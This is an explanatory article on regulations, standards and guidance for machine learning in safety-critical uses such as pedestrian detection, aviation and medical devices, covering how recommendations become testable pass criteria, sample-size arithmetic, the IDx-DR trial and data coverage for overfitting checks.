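# Deployment guidelines for AI in safety-critical tasks: what they ask for and how far they are met

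## What the guidance is and who issues it

Deployment guidelines for AI in safety-critical tasks are the laws, standards and published advice on what to check before people rely on a machine-learning system. A task is safety-critical if a wrong or missing output can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples are reading a scan for a tumour, braking a car and keeping two aircraft apart. Regulators, standards bodies, universities and industry groups have written such guidance, nearly all of it since 2020 and much of it for medicine, road vehicles or aviation.

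The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report on open research problems, defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below the level that society will tolerate in that setting, so a safe system still carries some risk. The tolerable level for an airliner differs from that for the same aircraft in military use. Engineering methods that predate machine learning have set a high standard. In 2022 the fatality risk in commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so someone who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

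### Why learned components need guidance of their own

A car might have a camera behind the windscreen and a program that looks for pedestrians in the picture and brakes when one is in the way. If this were ordinary software, its makers would start from written requirements, break them down into smaller ones, write code for each, and then test upwards from single functions to the whole car. Engineers call this the V-model. An assessor can trace each requirement to its code and test, and back again. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as fundamental to software approval for aircraft.

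Nobody can write "find the pedestrian" as a rule about pixels, though, because a person may be far away, half hidden by a parked van, or pushing a bicycle. Developers train a model instead. They collect photographs, have people mark the pedestrians, and run a learning procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's answers match the marks. The result is a machine-learning component, which is a part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from data rather than written rules. The top requirement still applies, but developers can't trace it down to individual settings, and a reviewer who read all the settings would learn almost nothing about which people the camera will miss.

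Much of the specification is therefore now in the data. If the photographs show hardly any wheelchair users, the specification has a gap that neither a code review nor a test on more photographs from the same collection will find. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes the same point about aircraft in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it.

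The established functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems and ISO 26262 for cars, deal mainly with faults such as a broken wire or a programming error. But a camera may overlook a wheelchair user even when every part of it works as designed. A newer road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448 of 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system runs as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. However, it addresses driving functions in general and does not specify how to build and check a model.

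Sources disagree about how much existing standards must change for AI. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by an engineering standards body, set out to establish "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that AI must meet the same standards as any other system in civil aviation. These positions are partly compatible, because a regulator can hold a learned component to the same level of safety but require a different kind of evidence that it reaches that level, which is roughly EASA's position. There is a real disagreement over "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can follow. The association considers them unsuitable for safety-critical use, which, taken literally,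 would rule out most deep neural networks, including the kind that detects pedestrians in camera images. EASA asks only for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context.

### Domain, shift and safety case

The maker of the pedestrian camera has to state the conditions in which it is meant to work, for example on town streets in one country, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 km/h. These conditions are the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD limits what the maker has to prove and defines when the driver, or the car's own software, should stop relying on the camera.

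Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Some shifts take the camera outside its operational design domain (ODD), as when a driver sets off in snow. Others happen within the ODD and are harder to notice. For example, electric scooters may become popular, so that people cross the street standing upright and motionless on them at 20 km/h, or the lens may get scratched over the years. The ODD's conditions still hold, but the test results now predict the camera's behaviour less well.

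A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a pedestrian-detection camera, the top claim might be that the risk of hitting a pedestrian stays below a tolerable level throughout the operational design domain (ODD). Narrower claims support it, such as that the model misses fewer than a set number of people and that the brakes respond in time, and each is backed by tests or analysis. The National Academies note that the approach works only as long as the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered. This condition matters more for a learned component, because the training data is the main record of which environments were considered.

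Designers also divide the total risk among the parts of a system and set a target for each. In functional safety, these targets are often safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies give examples: traffic lights at a junction might need SIL 1, and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft SIL 4. A higher level usually means more redundancy and stricter testing. But if one copy of a model overlooks a wheelchair user, a second copy will too. Adding a radar beside the camera would help more, because it senses people in a different way.

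### Five requests that recur

The documents differ in length and vocabulary, but most of them come back to some or all of the same five requests. For the pedestrian camera they amount to this:

- The developer should check for overfitting, which means that the model has learned features peculiar to its training photographs and will do worse on new ones.
- Each detection should come with a measure of its uncertainty, that is, of how likely it is to be wrong.
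- The system should recognise an out-of-distribution input, a picture so unlike the training data that earlier test results say little about it.
- The model should be robust, so that rain, glare, a dirty lens or deliberate tampering does not push its performance below an acceptable level.
- While the car is driving, the system should detect outputs that are probably wrong and switch to a fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to the driver.

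The documents ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system, so a tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks every output. The documents mostly let developers set the thresholds for passing.

### The main documents and where they stand

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the main binding law here. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and in August 2027 for AI inside products that other EU law already regulates (Annex I), such as medical devices. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed these duties. IntuitionLabs, a software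 vendor, gives the latest dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Companies will be able to show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The Commission proposed the delay partly because work on these standards was slow. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guides for companies that want to prepare. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Guide 9 explains the accuracy requirement, including overfitting and uncertainty, and Guide 10 covers robustness, including back-up systems and automatic shutdown. Both guides interpret Article 15 without adding any duties to it.

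Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance, and none of it is final. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, of March 2024, is 283 pages long. It sorts applications by the role people play. A Level 1 system assists a person, while a Level 2 system works with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight. A pedestrian camera that only sounds a warning would be Level 1, and one that brakes while the driver supervises would be Level 2. EASA states in the foreword that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but that applicants may use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. The agency may also refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles an open question within one certification project, so the advice can carry more weight for one applicant than it does in general. In June EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which extends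 the scheme to Level 3, where a system may run with no person present, and to techniques such as reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August.

The formal rules are coming in two parts. EASA published the first, a notice of proposed amendment numbered NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents the notice as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 15. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so the requirements reach aircraft through aviation's own rules. The Act treats road vehicles in much the same way. Halldale quotes EASA as ruling out learning during operation, so a developer may retrain a model offline but must then introduce the new version as a documented change. This makes assessment simpler, because the assessor can be sure that the model in use is the one that was tested.

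Public comments on this first part closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. The second part, which will connect the general specifications to the rules for particular fields of aviation, had not appeared by then, although EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) had scheduled its consultation for the first quarter of the year. The plan sets 2027 for both the field-specific rules and a decision on the general specifications, and 2028 for rules in remaining areas such as aerodromes. The 2027 dates look hard to meet because the second part is already more than five months late.

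An industry standard should supply much of the working detail. Since 2019 the European body EUROCAE and the American SAE International have run a joint committee on AI. Its main product is a standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, on how to develop and assure aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EASA expects to draw on it for means of compliance, the methods that a regulator accepts as showing that a requirement is met. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the text as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and gives mid-2027 dates for several supporting documents.

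In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten guiding principles for good machine-learning practice in medical devices. In January 2025, the FDA added draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they want to market an AI-enabled device. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in final form.

The remaining documents are voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, is general and applies to any field. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, ISO/PAS 8800 does the same for road vehicles, and UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. The University of York's AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component, in stages from safety requirements through data to deployment.

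| Document | Issuer | Date | Field | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | European Union | 2024 | High-risk AI | Binding once it applies | Latest start: December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Guides 9 and 10 | AESIA | By early 2026 | High-risk AI | Advice | Published |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | EASA | March 2024 | Aviation | Advice, unless a project document invokes it | In use; Issue 03 proposed |
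| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | November 2025 | Aviation | Proposal | Comments closed; decision planned for 2027 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE | Draft, August 2025 | Aviation | Voluntary; possible means of compliance | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |
| Good machine-learning practice principles | FDA and partners | 2021 | Medical devices | Advice | Published |
| Guidance on AI-enabled devices | FDA | January 2025 | Medical devices | Recommendations | Issued as a draft |
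| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 2023 | Any | Voluntary | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC | 2024 | Functional safety | Technical report | Published |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | 2024 | Road vehicles | Voluntary | Published |
| UL 4600 | UL | 2020, later revised | Autonomous vehicles | Voluntary | Published |
| AMLAS | University of York | 2021 | Any learned component | Voluntary method | Published |
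| *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* | National Academies | 2025 | Research policy | Advice | Published |

### What binds anyone today

No document in the table currently requires, on its own, that a manufacturer run any of the five checks. Article 15 will come closest once its application dates arrive. The others give advice, make proposals or describe a method.

Older laws fill some of the gap. An aircraft maker cannot sell an airliner without a certificate, and many medical devices need a regulator's permission before they reach patients. The authority can refuse if it finds the evidence for a learned component too weak, whatever the legal status of its guidance. The guidance therefore helps these companies anticipate the authority's questions, and EASA presents its Concept Paper as an early view of what it may expect from applicants. Companies are under much less pressure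 to follow guidance where no authority has to approve a product before sale. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no official has to examine the safety case for a pedestrian-detection camera before the car is sold. Each carmaker decides how much weight to give ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, though a court may make its own judgement after an accident.

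## How to turn a recommendation into a test

A carmaker can agree that its pedestrian camera should be accurate and robust without knowing what result would count as a failure. Before anyone can fail the camera, somebody has to fix six things. The list comes from no single standard. It is what a tester would need to know before starting work, and for the camera the answers might be these:

- The property is what the test is about, here the detection of people in the car's path.
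- The metric is how testers measure it, such as the share of encounters in which the camera reports a person too late for the car to stop.
- The threshold is the worst acceptable result, say fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 encounters.
- The test conditions are the streets, weather, speeds and people that the test has to include. For this camera they would be dry town streets in daylight, with a set share of children, wheelchair users and people half hidden by parked vans.
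- The sample size and confidence level determine how strong the evidence must be. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would give 95% confidence that the camera meets the threshold.
- The consequence of failing might be that the maker cannot sell the feature until a new version passes a fresh test.

A weak camera can pass more easily if the test lacks a metric, test conditions or a confidence level. Without a metric, the camera's maker can count video frames instead of encounters, and a camera that detects every person two seconds too late may still be right in 90% of frames. Without test conditions, the maker can test only with adults standing in the open at noon. Without a confidence level, 100 encounters with no misses would look like a perfect score, although a camera that misses 1 person in 50 has a 13% chance of getting that result.

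### What the wording fixes

Article 15 of the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Two of its paragraphs partly address how to measure this (European Commission, *Article 15*). One requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and the other requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy level and metric in the instructions for use. A buyer could therefore learn that a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 200, but could not tell from the article whether that rate is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

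In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators work on common rules, published ten principles that succeed those the FDA and its partners issued for medical devices in 2021. The FDA's web page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* directs readers to the new text. Principle 8 in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) calls for "methodologically and statistically sound test plans" that measure the device's performance independently of the training data. The 2021 wording, still on Health Canada's website in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, had only "statistically sound", and the revision added no numerical requirement. IMDRF's April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), links the principles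 to each stage of a device's life.

UL 4600 and AMLAS deal with the safety case, so they guide the argument that a test supports more than the test itself. The developer writes the claims in the safety case, including any thresholds.

| What a test must fix | Article 15 | IMDRF principle 8 | Safety case in the style of UL 4600 or AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Device performance | Whatever the claim states |
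| Metric | Provider chooses and declares it | Open | Developer chooses |
| Threshold | "Appropriate" | Open, though principle 6 calls for "clinically meaningful performance goals" | Developer chooses and gives reasons |
| Test conditions | Open | Lists what to consider, including patient subgroups, clinical setting and the people using the device | Developer describes them |
| Sample size and confidence | Open | "Statistically sound" | Must be enough to support the claim |
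| Consequence of failing | None in the article; the Act has penalties elsewhere | None | An unsupported claim leaves a hole in the argument |

Principle 8 is most specific about test conditions, which is useful because a device that works on one group of patients may fail on another. The safety-case approach leaves the most to the developer but requires the most explanation. It is hard to see how a provider could fail Article 15's accuracy requirement except in an extreme case, at least until harmonised standards specify numbers.

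People who need to show compliance have to work with this wording now. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a summary by a German research institute, translates the article into actions a company can take, some of them yes-or-no checks. Two of these are whether the documentation covers the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether someone has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A camera that overlooked every wheelchair user could pass both checks if its maker had run the tests and written down the result.

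### A complete criterion: the IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called retinopathy, which can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. The AI system IDx-DR examines photographs of both eyes in a primary care office and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, without a specialist reading the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it authorised in any field of medicine. The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its endpoints, statistics and design.

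The trial fixed all six items. The property was detecting more than mild disease, including swelling at the centre of the retina. The metrics were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with a 2.5% risk of error on each. The test conditions were ten primary care sites in the United States, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The plan called for at least 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. If the system had missed either threshold, the trial would have failed and the company would have lacked its main evidence for the FDA.

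The organisers also made it hard to change anything afterwards. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began, held the results in escrow and denied the company access to both. Three experienced readers at a separate centre graded a different and more detailed set of photographs by majority vote, without seeing the system's output.

The researchers could fully analyse results from 819 of the 900 people who enrolled, slightly fewer than the 845 planned in the trial protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (95% confidence interval 88.3% to 92.7%). Both intervals were above their thresholds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, so the system passed.

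However, the paper's abstract gives the pass marks as 85% and 82.5%. The methods section calls these the alternative hypotheses, meaning the performance the planners assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. The best estimate of sensitivity is above 85%, but the interval reaches down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the system detects at least 85% of cases. The trial was far too small to show that. If the true sensitivity were 87.2%, it would have needed roughly 2,300 people with the disease to have a good chance of ruling out anything below 85%.

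The test conditions mattered as much as the threshold. An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give several reasons for the drop. Newly trained clinic staff took poorer photographs than the specialists who supplied the reference images, which also covered more than twice as much of the retina. In the laboratory study, the experts had graded the same pictures that the system received, so neither they nor the system could notice disease outside them.

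How missing answers are counted also affects the score. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 33 people as too poor to use, and 10 of them had the disease. The reported sensitivity excludes these 10, and counting them as misses would lower it to about 83%. That would be harsh, since staff can send patients with unusable photographs to a specialist, but a test plan should specify how such cases will be counted.

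Later devices have had different numerical criteria. An FDA record from November 2022, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc*, lists the acceptance criteria for a rival system, AEYE-DS, as sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%. In a study of 531 people, AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) combines three such studies with more than 1,200 patients; several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the manufacturer. If the whole confidence interval must lie above the threshold, IDx-DR would have missed the 82% sensitivity threshold by 0.2 points.

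### How many encounters are enough

A few hundred patients were enough for the IDx-DR trial because it only had to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%. A pedestrian camera has to miss a much smaller share of people, so testing it takes many more cases.

Suppose that the camera has the same chance p of missing the person in every encounter, and that the encounters are independent, which means that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. A camera exactly at the limit, with p = 1/10,000, should have no more than a 5% chance of getting through by luck:

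(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ 29,956, or about 30,000 encounters. The rule of three approximates this by dividing 3 by the threshold.

Even good cameras can fail this test. One that misses only 1 person in 20,000 is twice as good as it has to be, but it would usually have at least one miss in 30,000 encounters and fail. A plan can allow for this by accepting a miss or two in a longer test. If it accepts one miss, n must satisfy (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05, so that the limit camera still has at most a 5% chance of passing. That takes about 47,400 encounters.

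| Misses the plan accepts | Encounters needed | Chance that a camera missing 1 in 20,000 passes | Chance that a camera missing 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

A maker that wants a good chance of passing therefore needs either a camera much better than the threshold or a much longer test. It also has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. Otherwise, a maker that planned for 30,000 encounters and had one miss could continue to 47,400 and claim a pass under the row that allows one miss. That second chance would raise the probability of passing for a camera exactly at the threshold from 5% to nearly 8%.

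The assumption of independence is easy to break. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 pictures in less than 17 minutes, perhaps of the same dozen people, which amounts to far fewer than 30,000 independent encounters. A related problem arises if developers look into a miss, retrain the model and run the same test again, because the test pictures have then in effect become training material. EASA's 2024 Concept Paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, warns that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set, so that the applicant needs a new, independent one.

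Fatal accidents are much rarer than missed pedestrians. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company that wants to show through driving alone that its automated cars do no worse would need about 300 million miles without a death, by the same formula. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 30 mph day and night would take more than 11 years to drive that far, and any major software change in that time would cast doubt on whether the earlier miles still count. Showing through flights alone that a new aircraft system keeps to the 2022 figure for commercial jets, 0.11 per million flights, would take about 27 million flights.

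Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, call this the "approval trap". Their framework supported the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. To avoid the trap, they test the parts separately and calculate the risk of the whole. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 tries may still have some chance of missing, so the calculation puts the three probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same person, which has a probability of

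p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000. Someone who tested only the complete car would need around 100,000 successful stops to arrive at the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately takes a hundredth of the data. Both figures are for an average estimate. The stricter 95% standard would require more than 270,000 stops.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds all three in 1 encounter out of 10,000. The car then fails to brake at least that often, which is nine times the predicted rate. A test of 1,000 encounters will probably contain no such case. To show by testing alone that shared failures are no more frequent than the predicted rate, the company would still have to collect the 270,000 encounters. It can instead give physical reasons why a camera, a radar and a lidar rarely fail together, and look for conditions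 in which they do. Werling and colleagues treat independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent failures. An assessor would do well to spend much of their time on that step.

Tests on complete cars are still practical where a driver can correct most errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a limit on how hard it can steer. One failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable, because the driver can usually correct a gentle drift. About 3,000 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this rate, and a small test fleet can drive that many hours in a few months.

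### Who should set the pass mark

The IDx-DR trial had thresholds because the company and the FDA settled on them for that one product. Most general guidance contains no such numbers, and authors disagree about whether this is a flaw.

EASA's Objective LM-02 illustrates the goal-based approach, in which the authority states an aim and leaves the methods and numbers to the developer. The applicant has to write down its requirements for training the model, including metrics for robustness and stability, "acceptable levels" for each, and the performance it expects on the test data. EASA says these levels are "to be defined and documented by the applicant" and generally depend on the use. The one restriction is that when the applicant tests whether small disturbances change the model's output, the size of those disturbances should be representative of the operational design domain (ODD). Later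 objectives have the applicant feed its final test results into the safety assessment and check the trained model against its requirements, so it can fail only against levels it chose itself.

One defence of this approach is that the right number for one system can be wrong for another. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the errors that remain, and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design. In the three-sensor example, a sensor that misses 3 people in 1,000 would be dangerous on its own but is tolerable as one of three. A standard with a single miss rate for all pedestrian detectors would be too lax for a car with one camera or needlessly strict for a car with three sensors.

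Defenders also say that fixed rules go out of date, and road vehicles offer some evidence. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, is based on the idea that engineers correct every error they find. Werling and colleagues point out that this does not work for perception, because a detector will always miss some people, however much it is improved. A rule that made sense for ordinary software became impossible to satisfy once cars had to interpret pictures. A numerical threshold set for today's detectors could also go out of date by becoming too easy to meet.

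The complaint that numbers encourage box-ticking is weaker, because vague wording can have much the same effect, as the yes-or-no checks for Article 15 show. A company with no threshold to meet can still produce a complete file of test reports. Companies would, however, tune their models to a public set of test pictures if passing on that set were all they needed.

Critics object that applicants set their own pass marks and often their own test conditions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets high-level objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, developed its own procedure for defining an ODD and tried it on a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others that researchers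 had written for the same use. Two applicants could therefore follow the same objective in good faith and still test their systems under different conditions.

For cars, the criticism is that a step is missing. A company may know what level of risk is tolerable for the whole vehicle, but the team that trains the pedestrian detector needs a permitted miss rate. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, assumes that someone has already worked this out under the older standards. Werling and colleagues say this has not been done for cars at Level 3 and above on SAE International's scale of driving automation, where the driver is no longer watching the road (EASA's levels are a separate scale). They add that ISO 21448 suggests breaking the overall target down but is vague about how to do it. They have their own framework to promote, but they have also taken a real product through approval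 and know where the standards gave them no help. They propose deriving the numbers through simulation and statistics, which the manufacturer would still have to do itself.

Supporters of safety cases reply that an independent assessor can challenge the developer's case. How much protection this gives depends on what the assessor disputes. If the camera's maker claims fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 encounters and offers 3,000 encounters without a miss as evidence, the assessor can reject the claim with simple arithmetic, since that evidence supports a rate of only about 1 in 1,000. An assessor can also check whether a sensor's miss rate follows from the target for the whole car, or whether the test pictures leave out wheelchair users.

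The target itself is harder to challenge. If the maker argues that 1 miss in 200 is tolerable because the driver is watching, the assessor may think this far too lenient but has no figure in the guidance to cite. The outcome then depends on who has the authority to decide. An aviation regulator can refuse approval, but an assessor hired by the maker can only write a critical report, and the maker may look for a more agreeable assessor next time.

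The National Academies found that the validity of a learned component rests partly on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. One example is the assumption that the unfamiliar objects used in testing resemble those the system will encounter later. An assessor can't confirm such an assumption from the file, but can require the developer to state it and plan for it being wrong.

Assessors are also in a weak position if they see only the evidence the developer selected. The National Academies recommend that a separate team draw up its own data requirements for verification and collect its own data. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently, because close agreement would suggest that the requirements are sound. This would cost more than reviewing documents, but it might reveal a group of pedestrians that the developer overlooked.

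The IDx-DR trial points to a workable compromise. General guidance can leave the number out, as long as the applicant and the authority agree on it in writing before the test and an outsider controls the software and the results. LM-02 partly does this by placing the acceptable levels in the planning documents. It does not require the applicant to state how many test cases it will use or with what confidence, although a separate EASA objective on generalisation bounds partly covers this. Case-by-case agreement also makes products harder to compare. IDx-DR and AEYE-DS do the same job and both passed, but they met different pass marks, and a clinic choosing between them would have to look these up to find that out.

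## Checking the data and the model for overfitting

A pedestrian-detection model can pass a strict test and still be dangerous if the test pictures resemble its training pictures more than they resemble the streets where it will be used. For instance, it may have overfitted to the look of the one road where the test car drove every morning. Overfitting widens the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on the data its developers used and its error in use.

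Developers can't observe the error in use before the camera is on the road, so they have to estimate it. They decide what data they need, check what they have collected and divide it into three sets. They train the model on the first set, tune it on the second and test it on the third, then try the finished model on data from somewhere else. EASA gives detailed advice on most of these steps. AESIA's Guide 9 treats overfitting as part of the accuracy that Article 15 requires. The medical-device principles that the FDA and its partners issued in 2021 focus on whether the data represent the patients and whether the test data are independent.

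### Deciding what data to collect

The first step is to define the operational design domain (ODD), which EASA asks the applicant to express as parameters with ranges (Objective DA-03). For the camera, these would include light level, speed, distance to the pedestrian, and sensor properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on another, so a maker could allow 50 km/h at noon but only 30 km/h at dusk.

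Objective DA-04 turns this into requirements for the data. The applicant has to state, among other things, how accurate the data must be, where they may come from, how people should label them, how completely they must cover the ODD and how independent the three sets must be. Labelling deserves particular attention because if the people who label the photographs skip pedestrians half hidden by parked vans, the model learns to skip them too. If the same people have also labelled the test photographs, the test counts each of these omissions as a correct answer.

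EASA also names errors that can enter during data collection, such as relying on a single source or using one camera for development and another in operation. Either error could leave a maker with a large, tidy dataset that doesn't represent the conditions in which the system will be used.

### Complete and representative data

Data are representative if each condition appears about as often as it does in use, and complete if they include every relevant condition. It is hard to achieve both. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair. A representative collection of 10,000 encounters then contains about 20 wheelchair users, which is too few to learn from and far too few to measure a miss rate. The maker can add several thousand more, but wheelchair users then make up a larger share of the data than of pedestrians on the street.

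Part of this problem is easy to solve, because the maker can weight each group by its true share when it calculates the overall result. If the camera misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users, the weighted miss rate is

0.998 × 1% + 0.002 × 20% ≈ 1.04%

The overall figure hardly changes, although the camera is clearly unsafe for one group. A maker therefore needs extra data on rare groups and a separate result for each.

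For simple quantities such as altitude or picture brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the distribution in the data with the expected one. It advises applicants to decide beforehand what a test has to show, so that they don't look for one that happens to pass. Pictures are harder to compare, because two collections can match in brightness while one shows only suburbs and the other only city centres, and nobody can list every possible background. The maker must also know how often each condition occurs on the street, and EASA admits that this information is hard to get. It expects a case-by-case assessment with several methods and a great deal of expert judgement.

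To check that the data are complete, EASA proposes dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. If the camera's ODD has ten parameters and the maker splits each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, boxes. For evaluating the trained model, EASA suggests a less demanding standard in Objective LM-16, which is that the tests cover all pairs of parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each give only 1,125 pairs of ranges, and a few dozen well-chosen tests could include them all. But these tests can miss a hazard that arises only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet road and a person in dark clothes.

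Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried the stricter reading, in which every relevant combination needs at least one test. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Divided into ranges, they give

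100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations

The team reduced the combinations to a manageable number in two stages. It first used a single range for the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft always flies level in its scenarios, and merged the nine kinds of previous advice into one. This left 192,000 combinations. The team then removed those in which the two aircraft could not pass within 100 feet of each other. An aircraft that can climb at 3,200 feet per minute climbs about 530 feet in ten seconds, so if ten seconds remain, the two can pass that close only if their heights now differ by less than about 630 feet. The team also left out encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which brought the total to 76,416.

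It then checked 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations against this list. The rows covered 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. The researchers expected a low figure because they had not designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset can still miss most combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can then simulate.

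The researchers emphasise that the constraints cut the space by 60% and discard no safety-relevant combination. However, the first stage had already removed 99.7% of the space, and that stage is valid only while the other aircraft flies level. If it may climb or descend, the total increases 32-fold. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also debatable, because a faulty model might advise the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft.

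A box counts as covered as soon as one scenario falls in it, whether or not the system responded correctly, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. The pedestrian camera would be a harder case than VerticalCAS, because the laws of motion don't determine which clothes can occur with which backgrounds, and the method does not yet handle parameters that are unordered categories.

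### Splitting the data, tuning and testing once

Under Objective DM-06, the applicant divides the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose between them, and they keep the test set for the end. (The name is confusing, because "external validation" means a test on outside data, which comes later.)

Tuning is largely a search for the right complexity. A model that is too simple overlooks people in awkward postures however many photographs it is trained on, an error statisticians call bias. A model that is too complex has high variance, meaning it would have turned out quite differently with another batch of photographs. Under Objective LM-07, the applicant weighs bias against variance. A common way to estimate variance is to divide the data into, say, five parts and train the model five times,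 leaving out a different part each time. If the five versions perform very differently on the parts they were not trained on, the model is probably too complex for the data.

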